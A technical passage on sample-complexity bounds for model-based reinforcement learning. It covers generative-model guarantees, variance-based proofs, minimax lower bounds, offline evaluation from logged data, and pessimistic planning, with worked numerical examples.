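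| Proof | 10 states, 2 actions | 1,000 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound over policies | 272,000 | 46.3 million |
| L1 error of each distribution | 209,000 | 11.4 million |
| Optimal value function only | 10.8 million | 20.9 million |

With ten actions, the proof with $V^*$ needs fewer samples than the policy union bound only above about 420 states, and fewer than the L1 proof only above about 1,940. Longer horizons raise the first threshold. At a discount of 0.99, the bracket is 9,800 and the threshold with ten actions is about 73,000 states.

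Combining the last two proofs gives a much better bound than either. By step 1 of the basic proof, the planning loss is at most the amount by which the learned model undervalues $\pi^*$ plus the amount by which it overvalues $\hat\pi$. The undervaluation depends only on errors in the average of $V^*$, so it is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The overvaluation comes from one-step errors in the average of $\hat V^*$, which depends on the data. We can write $\hat V^*$ as $V^*$ plus a difference. The $V^*$ part again contributes at most $e$ to each one-step error. The difference is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, so if $w$ bounds the L1 error of every distribution, its contribution is at most $\gamma w$ times that. Over the effective horizon, this adds up to

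$$D\le\frac{e}{1-\gamma}\left(2+\frac{\gamma w}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The bound uses two inequalities, each with half the failure probability. For a loss of at most 1, it requires 135,000 samples per pair in the small problem and 361,000 in the large one, compared with 11.4 million from the L1 proof alone. The number of states now appears mainly in $w$. Once $w$ is well below $1-\gamma$, the bound has only two horizon factors and barely depends on the number of states. Making $w$ that small takes about $|S|^2|A|/(1-\gamma)^2$ samples in total, ignoring constants. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports a threshold of the same order for the policy guarantee that Azar and colleagues proved in 2013.

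### Bernstein's inequality

All of these bounds still allow for values that vary over their full possible range. Bernstein's inequality depends mainly on how much they actually vary. For independent variables with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and a range of width $b$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\bar X-\mu|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2b\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The range appears only in the second term, which shrinks faster as $n$ grows.

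In the machine example, the optimal values are 6.875 for the working state and 5.625 for the faulty state. After a fast run the two states are equally likely, so the standard deviation of the next value is 0.625. With 10,000 samples and $\delta=0.05$, Bernstein's inequality bounds the error in the average next value by 0.019, while Hoeffding's inequality with a range of 10 gives 0.136. With ten samples, the second term in Bernstein's bound is larger than the first, and the bounds are 3.0 for Bernstein and 4.3 for Hoeffding.

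This alone does not improve the worst case. If half the next states are worth 10 and half are worth 0, the standard deviation is 5, and the first term of Bernstein's bound equals Hoeffding's. But as noted for the basic bound, such extreme uncertainty can't recur at every step, which is why the total-variance argument gives a sharper bound.

### The total variance of the return

Let $T^\pi(s)$ be the variance of the total discounted reward when the agent follows $\pi$ from state $s$. Let $\sigma_\pi^2(s)$ be the part that comes from the next transition, which is $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V^\pi(s')$. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that

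$$T^\pi(s)=\sigma_\pi^2(s)+\gamma^2\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,T^\pi(s').$$

This is a Bellman equation with variances in place of rewards and $\gamma^2$ in place of $\gamma$. It holds because the deviation of the return from its mean is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the randomness of the next state. The second is the deviation of the later rewards from the value of that state, which has mean zero whatever the next state is. The two parts are therefore uncorrelated, so their variances add.

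Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the expected sum of the one-step variances along a trajectory, weighted by $\gamma^{2t}$, equals $T^\pi(s)$. Since the return lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, this expectation is at most $R_{\max}^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, however long the horizon.

Value errors accumulate in proportion to standard deviations, with weights $\gamma^t$, so one more step is necessary. Agarwal and colleagues show that

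$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\sigma_\pi(s_t)\right]\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\max_s T^\pi(s)}\le\frac{\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}.$$

The proof first bounds an average of square roots by the square root of the average. It then replaces the weights $\gamma^t$ by $\gamma^{2t}$, which loosens the bound by at most a factor of 2 inside the root.

At a discount of 0.99 with rewards up to 1, the standard deviation at a single step can be as large as 50. The inequality limits the sum to 1,414, whereas it would be 5,000 if every step could reach 50. For the machine's optimal policy at discount 0.9, the standard deviation of the return is 0.85 from the working state and 1.01 from the faulty one. The largest sum is 4.0, and the first inequality gives a bound of 4.5.

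Together with Bernstein's inequality, this removes half a horizon factor from the value error of a fixed policy, which then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n(1-\gamma)^3}$. (Some of these errors accumulate according to the learned model and not the true one. Azar and colleagues show that the variances in the two models are close enough for this to add only terms that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.) The number of samples grows with the third power of the effective horizon instead of the fourth. In their 2012 theorem,

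$$n=\frac{68}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{12|S||A|}{\delta}$$

samples per pair are enough to estimate $Q^*$ to within $\varepsilon$, for rewards up to 1 and any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

The constant is large. In the ten-state example, an error just below 1 requires about 576,000 samples per pair by this formula and 27,000 by the cruder inequality $E\le e/(1-\gamma)$. This formula gives the smaller sample count only when the effective horizon exceeds about 175.

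The theorem covers the estimated values. Converting them into a policy by the earlier argument adds another horizon factor to the loss, so the required number of samples would grow with the fifth power of the effective horizon. The 2013 paper avoids this, but only for losses below a constant times $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)|S|}$. With 1,000 states and a discount of 0.9, this limit is about 0.1 times the constant.

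### Separating the learned values from the samples

The remaining obstacle is that bounding how much the learned model overvalues $\hat\pi$ requires controlling averages of $\hat V^*$. Because $\hat V^*$ depends on the samples, neither Hoeffding's nor Bernstein's inequality applies directly. The basic proof avoided this problem by using true values. The combined bound handled it with the L1 error and therefore needed a large sample. Agarwal and colleagues found a way to handle it with fewer samples.

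For any state $s$ and number $u$, we can change the learned model so that an agent that reaches $s$ stays there forever and collects rewards worth $u$ in total. The optimal values in this modified model don't depend on the samples from $s$, because the agent never leaves $s$. Bernstein's inequality therefore applies to those samples and the modified values for any $u$ fixed in advance.

If $u$ equals $\hat V^*(s)$, the modified model has the same optimal values as the original learned model. For example, the unlucky machine operator's learned model gives values of 7.53 for the working state and 6.16 for the faulty one. If we fix the working state's value at $u$, the samples of repair alone determine the faulty state's value, which is $0.818u$ for any $u$ of at least about 1.2. Setting $u=7.53$ gives 6.16 again. The samples of running the machine affect this calculation only through $u$.

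Since $u$ can't be set to 7.53 in advance, the proof uses a grid of candidate values. Changing $u$ by some amount changes every value in the modified model by at most that amount, so a nearby grid point is good enough. The crude bound on $E$ also limits the interval the grid must cover. Agarwal and colleagues use $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ points per state, which is 100 at a discount of 0.9. The union bound covers these points for every state-action pair, and the grid adds only $\ln100\approx4.6$ to the logarithm. Arguments of this kind are called leave-one-out arguments because each part of the proof uses a version of the model that leaves out one part of the data.

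The resulting theorem, for discounts of at least 0.5 and rewards up to 1, guarantees a planning loss of at most $\varepsilon$ with

$$n=\frac{c\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{c|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$$

samples per pair, where $c$ is a constant that the paper does not specify. Any planning algorithm will do. If its policy falls short of the best value in the learned model by $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the guarantee weakens by at most $9\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}/(1-\gamma)$.

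Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples is smaller than the number of unknown transition probabilities whenever $\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $1/((1-\gamma)^3|S|)$. The planner can therefore find a good policy even with too little data to learn an accurate model.

The theorem covers losses only up to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ because Bernstein's inequality involves the variance of $\hat V^*$, while the total-variance argument applies to the true values of $\hat\pi$. The gap between these two functions is the error being bounded, so the error appears on both sides of the inequality. On the right it is multiplied by a factor proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$. Solving for the error requires this factor to be below 1, so $n$ must be at least of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

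### Reaching the full range of accuracy

Li and colleagues extend the guarantee to every loss up to the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$. They expand the value error into a series whose first term accumulates errors according to the true transition probabilities, which do not depend on the samples. Each later term contains one more factor of estimation error. About $\ln(1/(1-\gamma))$ terms are enough, and the argument works once $n$, the number of samples per state-action pair, exceeds the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount of 0.99, this lowers the minimum $n$ from about 10,000 to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

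The series requires a policy that is nearly independent of each pair's samples, so Li and colleagues apply the leave-one-out argument to the policy instead of its values. Their modified models trap the agent only if it takes one particular action in $s$. But a policy is harder to approximate than a value, because a tiny change in $u$ can change the best action when two actions are nearly tied.

To prevent ties, the algorithm adds a tiny random amount to each reward before planning. With high probability, the value of the best action in every state of the learned model then exceeds the others by a small margin, and a sufficiently fine grid contains a $u$ with the same optimal policy. For 1,000 states, ten actions, a discount of 0.9 and a target loss of 1, the random amounts in the proof are below $10^{-21}$, and the grid has about $10^{32}$ points. But the natural logarithm of the grid's size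 is about 74, compared with 2,303 for the number of policies. A second version of the algorithm leaves the rewards unchanged and draws a small random tolerance. In each state, it checks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose learned value is within this tolerance of the best.

The guarantees compare as follows, ignoring constants. In all three, the number of samples per pair grows with $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, up to logarithms:

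| Policy guarantee | Largest loss covered | With 1,000 states and discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2013 | $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\lvert S\rvert}$ | 0.3 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 100 |

A bound with a better growth rate can still require more samples in practice. For 1,000 states, ten actions, a discount of 0.9 and a loss of 1, the explicit inequality in Li and colleagues' proof gives about 27 million samples per state-action pair, while the simple combined bound gives 361,000. Li and colleagues' bound requires fewer samples only for much longer horizons or far more states.

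For problems with a fixed number of steps $H$ and separate transition probabilities at each step, Li and colleagues need no random rewards, because the policy for later steps is independent of the samples from earlier ones. The number of samples for each combination of state, action and step grows with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Since there are $|S||A|H$ combinations, the total grows with $H^4$.

### The matching lower bound

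The failing device from the simulation lemma shows why the third power of the effective horizon is unavoidable. If the device survives each step with probability $p$, its value is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. The observed survival rate contains all the information in $n$ samples, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the discount and the survival probability are both 0.9, the estimated value has a standard deviation of about $7.5/\sqrt n$ for large $n$. If both are 0.99, it is about $249/\sqrt n$. A horizon ten times as long therefore requires about 1,100 times as many samples for the same precision.

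Azar and colleagues build their lower bound from states that are likely to return to themselves, like the working state of this device. They prove that, for small enough $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there are problems in which every algorithm needs a total of at least

$$\frac{|S||A|}{c_1(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|S||A|}{c_2\delta}$$

samples to estimate $Q^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. This holds even if the algorithm can decide which pairs to sample more often.

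Their theorem is about estimating values. For policies, Agarwal and colleagues cite it and a 2018 result by Sidford and colleagues to conclude that, apart from a logarithmic factor, their own bound is the best possible for losses up to 1. Li and colleagues argue that the lower bound extends to losses of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. If so, no method can guarantee a policy better than a random guess with fewer than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ samples per pair.

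Certainty-equivalence planning is therefore minimax optimal in this setting, meaning that no other method has a substantially better guarantee for the hardest problems. This result makes precise, for finite problems, Hardt and Recht's remark that the approach is often near optimal. The upper and lower bounds both contain the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs, and neither contains $|S|\ln|A|$. With a generative model and an unrestricted planner, the term $\ln|\Pi|$ in the basic bound is thus an artifact of the proof.

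### Recent extensions

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, apply these ideas to an agent that maximises its long-run average reward while keeping the long-run average of a second score, such as a safety score, above a threshold. Their algorithm multiplies the second score by a weight, adds the result to the reward, and plans in the learned model. It then adjusts the weight and plans again with the same data. This can produce many policies, all of which depend on that data.

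Covering every possible policy would again introduce a factor of $|S|$, so the proof covers only the policies that the algorithm can produce. The algorithm chooses Lagrange multipliers from a fixed grid, and each multiplier leads to one policy. For an accuracy of 0.1, the published settings give about 490 million multipliers, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 20. The proof handles the policies' dependence on the data as Li and colleagues' proof does, with random changes to the rewards and a leave-one-out argument.

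If the agent may miss the threshold by $\varepsilon$, the number of samples per pair grows with $(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $B$ bounds the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep visiting, and $H$ bounds how much the starting state can affect the long-run total. If the agent may not miss the threshold at all, the number also grows with $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which some policy can exceed the threshold. For this case, Wei and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for algorithms that sample all pairs equally. Their upper bounds assume a limit on every policy's accumulated standard deviation, whereas such a limit is derived in the proofs of the discounted theorems.

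*Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) studies problems in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.

### Consequences for restricted planners

The argument with $V^*$ requires the rewards to be fixed before sampling, because $V^*$ depends on them. If someone can choose the rewards after seeing the data, a bound for one value function is no longer enough. Steier reports that agents that explore to prepare for any later reward function need about $|S|$ times as much data. The L1 proof covers this case because it applies to all value functions at once.

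Comparing single actions also requires that the planner can choose its action in each state separately, which an arbitrary policy class may not allow. Certifying the value of every policy is harder than finding a good policy and has its own lower bounds.

Affordance sets satisfy both conditions, because the allowed pairs form an MDP of their own. The proof with $V^*$ works there with the value function of the best allowed policy, and the estimation error is at most

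$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{AF}|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

On the 19 by 19 grid, reducing the allowed actions per cell from four to two lowered the estimation term of the policy-counting bound by about 29 per cent. In this bound, the same restriction halves the number of state-action pairs from 1,444 to 722 but lowers the estimation term by only 3 per cent. A restriction can still prevent mistakes in particular problems, and the rule to repair every faulty machine did so with one sample per pair. In the worst case, however, the main statistical benefit of restricting actions is that the planner has fewer pairs to sample, half as many on the grid.

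## Logged data with uneven coverage

The theorems so far assume $n$ independent next-state samples for every state-action pair. Logs of past operation rarely satisfy this assumption, because they consist of trajectories from a behaviour policy, the policy that ran the system at the time. The number of samples per pair is random, and it can be small or zero because the behaviour policy may have tried some actions rarely or never. Later samples also depend on earlier ones, because each outcome affects which pairs come next.

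This dependence can bias a simple count. Suppose an operator runs a working machine fast, runs it fast once more if it survives, and then stops. The true survival rate is 0.5 per run. With probability 0.5 the machine fails on the first run, and the recorded rate is 0. With probability 0.25 it survives only the first run, and the rate is 0.5. With probability 0.25 it survives both, and the rate is 1. The recorded rate averages 0.375, below the true rate, because a failure on the first run ends the record before a later survival can raise the rate.

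### Martingale differences and random counts

If each run counts as its outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure) minus 0.5, and a run that never took place counts as 0, the sum is −0.5, 1 or 0 in the three cases above. The mean of this sum is zero, so the bias came only from dividing by a random number of runs.

Such numbers are martingale differences. A sequence $D_1,D_2,\dots$ has this property if the mean of each $D_i$, given everything that happened before it, is zero. The past may still influence the size of $D_i$ or decide whether it is zero. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to these sequences. If $|D_i|\le c_i$ for every $i$, then

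$$\Pr\left(\left|\sum_{i=1}^kD_i\right|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sum_ic_i^2}\right).$$

Hoeffding's proof used independence to split the mean of a product of exponentials into a product of means. Here we average over the last difference first, with the past held fixed. The conditional mean of its exponential has the same upper bound whatever the past was, so we can take that bound outside the overall mean and repeat the step for the difference before it. If each $D_i$ is the deviation of a variable with range $b$ from its conditional mean, the same argument gives the bound $2\exp(-2\varepsilon^2/(kb^2))$, as for independent samples.

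Freedman's inequality uses variances instead. Let $|D_i|\le M$, and let $W$ be the sum of the variances of the $D_i$, each given its past. Then

$$\Pr\left(\left|\sum_iD_i\right|\ge\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ W\le\sigma^2\right)\le2\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2(\sigma^2+M\varepsilon/3)}\right).$$

Azuma-Hoeffding and Freedman's inequality give very different bounds for rare state-action pairs. Suppose a log has 10,000 steps, of which 100 are fast runs. Any step could have been a fast run, so Azuma-Hoeffding over all steps bounds the total deviation by 136 at a failure probability of 0.05. Dividing by the 100 runs gives 1.36, which is useless because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. Freedman's inequality uses only the variance of the actual runs, which totals 25, and gives 0.14, close to the 0.136 that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 100 independent runs.

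Freedman's bound covers only outcomes with $W\le25$, however, and $W$ depends on how many fast runs the log happens to contain. A union bound over the possible counts solves this problem. Let $N$ be the number of times a pair appears in the log, $m$ the largest number possible, and $V$ a function with range $b$ that does not depend on the data, such as the true value function of a policy. Number the visits to the pair, and let $D_i$ be the deviation of $V$ at the $i$-th next state from its mean, or 0 if there is no $i$-th visit. For a fixed $k$, Azuma-Hoeffding limits the sum of the first $k$ differences. If each $k$ from 1 to $m$ gets a failure probability of $\delta/m$, the limits hold for all $k$ at once and therefore for the random $N$. Dividing by $N$ gives

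$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^NV(s'_i)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\right|\le b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With $m=10{,}000$ and $N=100$, the width for a survival rate rises from 0.136 to 0.254.

We can repeat the basic proof with $2m|S||A||\Pi|/\delta$ inside the logarithm and the smallest count in place of $n$. In the ten-state example, a log of 200,000 steps with 10,000 visits to each of the 20 pairs gives a bound of 7.2 instead of 5.2. If the rarest pair has only 2,000 visits, the bound is 16, which is more than any policy can lose. Uneven coverage therefore loosens the bound more than dependence does here.

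The union bound over counts is unnecessary if each step of an episode has its own transition probabilities and a fixed behaviour policy generates independent episodes. A state-action pair then occurs at most once per episode at a given step, and whether it occurs depends only on earlier steps. Once we know which episodes visit the pair at that step, the next states are independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly.

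### How long the log must be

The remaining task is to show that $N$ is large enough. If a pair appears in each of $n$ independent episodes with probability $p$, the multiplicative Chernoff bound states that

$$\Pr\left(N<(1-\theta)pn\right)\le e^{-\theta^2pn/2}$$

for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose $p=0.01$ and we want at least 100 visits. With 10,000 episodes the average is 100, but there is a 49 per cent chance of fewer. For a failure probability of 0.05, we set $(1-\theta)pn=100$ and $\theta^2pn/2=\ln20$. The solution is $pn\approx128$, or about 12,800 episodes.

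| Requirement for a pair with visit probability 0.01 | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 100 visits on average | 10,000 |
| At least 100 visits with probability 0.95, exact calculation | about 11,700 |
| The same, by the Chernoff bound | about 12,800 |
| At least 100 visits to each of 200 such pairs, all with probability 0.95 | about 15,000 |

The last row uses another union bound, which replaces $\ln20$ with $\ln4{,}000$. Covering 200 pairs instead of one takes only 17 per cent more episodes, whereas covering a pair ten times as rare would take ten times as many.

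If the visit probability is zero, even an arbitrarily long log cannot guarantee a small planning loss. Suppose a factory has always run its working machine slow, which is worth 6.9. Running it fast is worth 10 if that never causes a fault and 3.8 if it always does. The log is the same in both cases. A planner loses 3.1 if it chooses slow running in the first case or fast running in the second.

### Evaluating every policy from one log

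Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many logged episodes are enough to estimate the values of all policies at once, a task they call uniform offline policy evaluation (uniform OPE). Each episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and every step has its own transition probabilities. Their estimator computes each policy's value in the learned model.

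Their measure of coverage, $d_m$, is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any state-action pair at any step. Since the probabilities at each step add up to 1, $d_m$ is at most $1/(|S||A|)$ if every pair can occur. By the Chernoff bound with $\theta=1/2$, all counts reach at least half their expected size once

$$n\ge\frac{8}{d_m}\ln\frac{H|S||A|}{\delta}.$$

The formal definition takes the minimum only over state-action pairs that the behaviour policy visits. It requires the policy to visit every reachable state, but not to try every action there. The factory that never ran its machine fast would satisfy the definition, even though its log contains no information about running fast. The results for all policies need the stronger condition that the behaviour policy tries every action in every reachable state.

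For one policy fixed in advance, the error in the estimated value is a sum with one term per step. Each term averages the error in the model's estimate of the next state's expected true value, weighted by the estimated probability of reaching each state-action pair. These weights depend only on data from earlier steps, so the terms are martingale differences and Freedman's inequality applies. The sum of their variances stays small because the total variance of the return is at most $H^2$. A number of episodes proportional to $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ is therefore enough, up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms.

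There are $|A|^{H|S|}$ deterministic policies when the action may depend on the step. A union bound over all of them multiplies the requirement by about $H|S|\ln|A|$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error is then at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{H^3|S|\ln(c'H|S||A|/\delta)}{n\,d_m}}$$

plus a term that shrinks as $1/n$, where $c$ and $c'$ are unspecified constants. For a smaller class fixed before the data, the same union bound gives a requirement that grows with $H^2\ln|\Pi|/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$.

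Yin and colleagues also consider a local class that depends on the data. It contains every policy whose value in the learned model is within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the best, from every state and step. If $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}\le\sqrt H/|S|$ and $n$ exceeds a constant times $H^2\ln(H|S||A|/\delta)/d_m$, the largest error in this class is at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\ln(H|S||A|/\delta)}{n\,d_m}}.$$

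The results compare as follows, ignoring constants, logarithms and faster-shrinking terms:

| Policies covered | Episodes sufficient for error $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| One fixed policy | $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Policies near the best in the learned model | $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |
| All deterministic policies | $H^3\lvert S\rvert/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |
| All policies, including those that randomise | $H^4\lvert S\rvert/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ |

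### Whether the number of states is unavoidable

The lower bound in the same paper applies when $\varepsilon$ is small enough and $n$ is below a constant times $H^3/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$. For every estimator, there is then an environment where, with at least a fixed probability, the error is at least $\varepsilon$ for some deterministic policy. This bound depends on the number of states only through $d_m$, which left a gap of a factor of $|S|$ between the upper and lower bounds for all deterministic policies.

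The lower bound for evaluation is derived from the one for planning. Accurate values for all policies would identify a nearly optimal one, by step 1 of the basic proof, so evaluation needs at least as many episodes as planning. This argument can't show whether evaluation needs more episodes than planning, so it leaves the gap open.

That cost appears in a second lower bound, from Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, and define $d_m$ from visit probabilities averaged over the steps. For $n$ above a constant times $|S|/d_m$, up to a logarithm, any model-based estimator has a largest error of at least

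$$C\sqrt{\frac{H^2|S|}{n\,d_m}}$$

with at least a fixed probability in some environment. The all-policy lower bound therefore does contain a factor of $|S|$.

A two-step problem shows where the dependence on $|S|$ comes from. Suppose that in each state at the second step, one action earns 1 and another earns 0. Choosing a policy then amounts to choosing the set of states in which the agent collects the reward. The error in the policy's estimated value equals the error in the estimated probability of that set. For the worst set, this error is half the L1 error of the estimated next-state distribution, and no estimator can reduce that L1 error below the order of $\sqrt{|S|/N}$ in every environment.

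The lower bound for model-based estimators also holds for every other method, with a constant half as large. Suppose another method estimated every policy's value to within $\varepsilon$. We could then search for a transition function under which every policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of its estimate. The true function meets this condition, so the search succeeds and gives a model-based estimator whose values are within $2\varepsilon$ of the truth.

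### Why planning can need less data than evaluation

In the example with 1,000 rooms, the planner loses nothing even though the learned model greatly overvalues one policy. After 10,000 visits to the start state, the model still typically overvalues some policy by about 0.126, with a single reward of 1. For a policy chosen in advance, the error in its estimated value has a standard deviation of at most 0.005.

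The theorem for the local class generalizes this argument. A planner needs accurate values only for the best policy and the one it chooses. When each step has its own transition probabilities, the best learned values of the later steps are again independent of the current step's samples, so the proof needs no union bound over policies. The values of any other policy in the local class differ from these by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, and the L1 error bounds the effect of that difference. The limit on $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ keeps this effect no larger than the rest of the bound. With 20 steps and 1,000 states, the limit is about 0.0045.

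If all steps share the same transition probabilities, each pair has up to $H$ times as many samples, but the learned values now depend on them. Yin and Wang again use a model in which the agent stays in one state forever. A grid of candidate values, as in the leave-one-out argument for discounted problems, would have to cover $H$ values per state and would add a factor of about $H$. They instead use a single modified model, in which remaining in the state from any step onwards earns its true optimal value. The planner doesn't know that value, but the proof only needs it to be independent of the samples. For the local class, now with $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}\le\sqrt{H/|S|}$, the largest error is at most

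$$C\left[\sqrt{\frac{H^2\iota}{n\,d_m}}+\frac{H^{2.5}\sqrt{|S|}\,\iota}{n\,d_m}\right],\qquad\iota=\ln\frac{H|S||A|}{\delta}.$$

The abstract gives only the rate from the first term, $H^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$. The second term comes from the difference between the modified and the learned values, and it is smaller than the first only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/\sqrt{H|S|}$. With 20 steps and 1,000 states, this threshold is 0.007 out of a maximum return of 20. At $\varepsilon=1$, the second term requires about 140 times as many episodes as the first. Yin and Wang acknowledge that their technique can't remove this dependence on $|S|$.

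If the planner must be ready for any reward function, the full factor of $|S|$ returns, and the guarantee requires on the order of $H^2|S|/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. For $K$ reward functions fixed in advance, the main term grows only with $\ln K$.

### Pessimism

All of these guarantees depend on $d_m$, so a single rare pair weakens them even if no sensible policy would use it. For certainty-equivalence planning, the weaker guarantees reflect a real risk. Suppose the machine's log has 100,000 samples of every pair except fast running, which it contains only once. The machine survives that one run with probability 0.5. If it does, the learned model predicts that it always will and gives fast running a value of 10, and the resulting plan has a loss of 1.375. More samples of the other pairs do not reduce this risk.

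Pessimism subtracts an uncertainty term before choosing, as the planner with unequal prior weights did earlier. Let $\hat V(\pi)$ be a policy's estimated value from a start distribution, $V(\pi)$ its true value, and $w(\pi)$ a width such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\le w(\pi)$ for every policy in the class. The planner chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat V(\pi)-w(\pi)$. For any policy $\pi$ in the class,

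$$V(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\hat\pi)-w(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi)-w(\pi)\ge V(\pi)-2w(\pi).$$

The first and last inequalities use the widths, and the middle one follows from how the planner chose $\hat\pi$. The final bound does not include the width of $\hat\pi$, so if $\pi$ is the best policy in the class, the estimation error is at most $2w(\pi)$, however poorly the log covers the other policies.

In the machine example, a policy's value error depends only on the pairs it uses, so the basic proof gives each policy a width based on the smallest count among those pairs. With a discount of 0.9 and $\delta=0.05$, the width is about 0.57 for the policy that runs slow and repairs, and about 180 for any policy that runs fast. The pessimistic planner chooses the slow policy, which is guaranteed to lose at most 1.14 and has a true loss of zero.

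*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the gain as moving from coverage of all policies to coverage of a single policy. The usual measure of single-policy coverage is the concentrability coefficient, $C^*$. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy, $\pi^*$, visits a pair to how often the behaviour policy does. If the behaviour policy follows $\pi^*$ in 90 per cent of episodes, $C^*$ is at most 1.11, although $d_m$ may be tiny. Steier notes that reliable improvement requires further assumptions if $C^*$ is infinite.

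Pessimistic planning in a learned model is close to the best possible under this condition. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound for discounted problems that matches the guarantee for pessimistic planning up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound applies to losses up to $1/(672(1-\gamma))$.

Pessimism can't make up for data missing from the log. If the factory never ran its machine fast, a pessimistic planner runs it slow and loses 3.1 whenever running it fast would have been safe. The planner's guarantee is relative to policies that the log covers well. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) bounds the policy's loss for a planner that considers only actions with enough support in the data. The bound depends on a coverage gap, the error in the estimated Q-function, and the pessimism penalty. The coverage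 gap is a restriction loss in which the log determines the restriction.

### A policy class without overlap

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, apply pessimism to an explicit policy class in contextual bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. The log records the propensity, the behaviour policy's probability of choosing each action. Earlier guarantees assumed overlap, meaning that every action has at least some minimum propensity in every context.

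To estimate a policy's value, they can keep the observations in which the logged action matches the policy's choice and weight each reward by one over the propensity. An action that the behaviour policy took 1 per cent of the time gets a weight of 100. The estimate is unbiased but varies greatly for policies that prefer rare actions. (Their full estimator also uses predicted rewards to reduce this variation.) The width is $w(\pi)=\beta U(\pi)$, where $U(\pi)$ approximates the standard deviation of the estimate and

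$$\beta=10\sqrt{2\left(d_N\ln(TK^2)+\ln(16/\delta)\right)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of observations, $K$ is the number of actions, and $d_N$ is the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most $2\beta U(\pi_\Pi)$, where $\pi_\Pi$ is the best policy in the class. The bound depends on the coverage of $\pi_\Pi$ but not on that of the other policies. It still depends on the size of the class, because the widths must hold for every policy at once.

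If the best policy's actions always have propensity at least $C$, the loss shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d_N/(CT)}$, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound, for a planner that maximises the plain estimate, has the same form but replaces $C$ with the smallest propensity of any action. If the best actions have propensity 0.5 and the rarest has 0.001, the earlier bound is about 22 times as large.

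Jin and colleagues also show that any method has an average loss of at least $0.12\sqrt{d_N/(CT)}$ on the hardest problem. The upper bound grows at the same rate, but its constant is much larger. With $d_N=5$, two actions, $C=0.5$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million observations, the upper bound is about 0.36 and the lower bound about 0.0004. With 100,000 observations, the upper bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. For practical use, they suggest choosing $\beta$ by cross-validation, but the stated guarantee then no longer applies.

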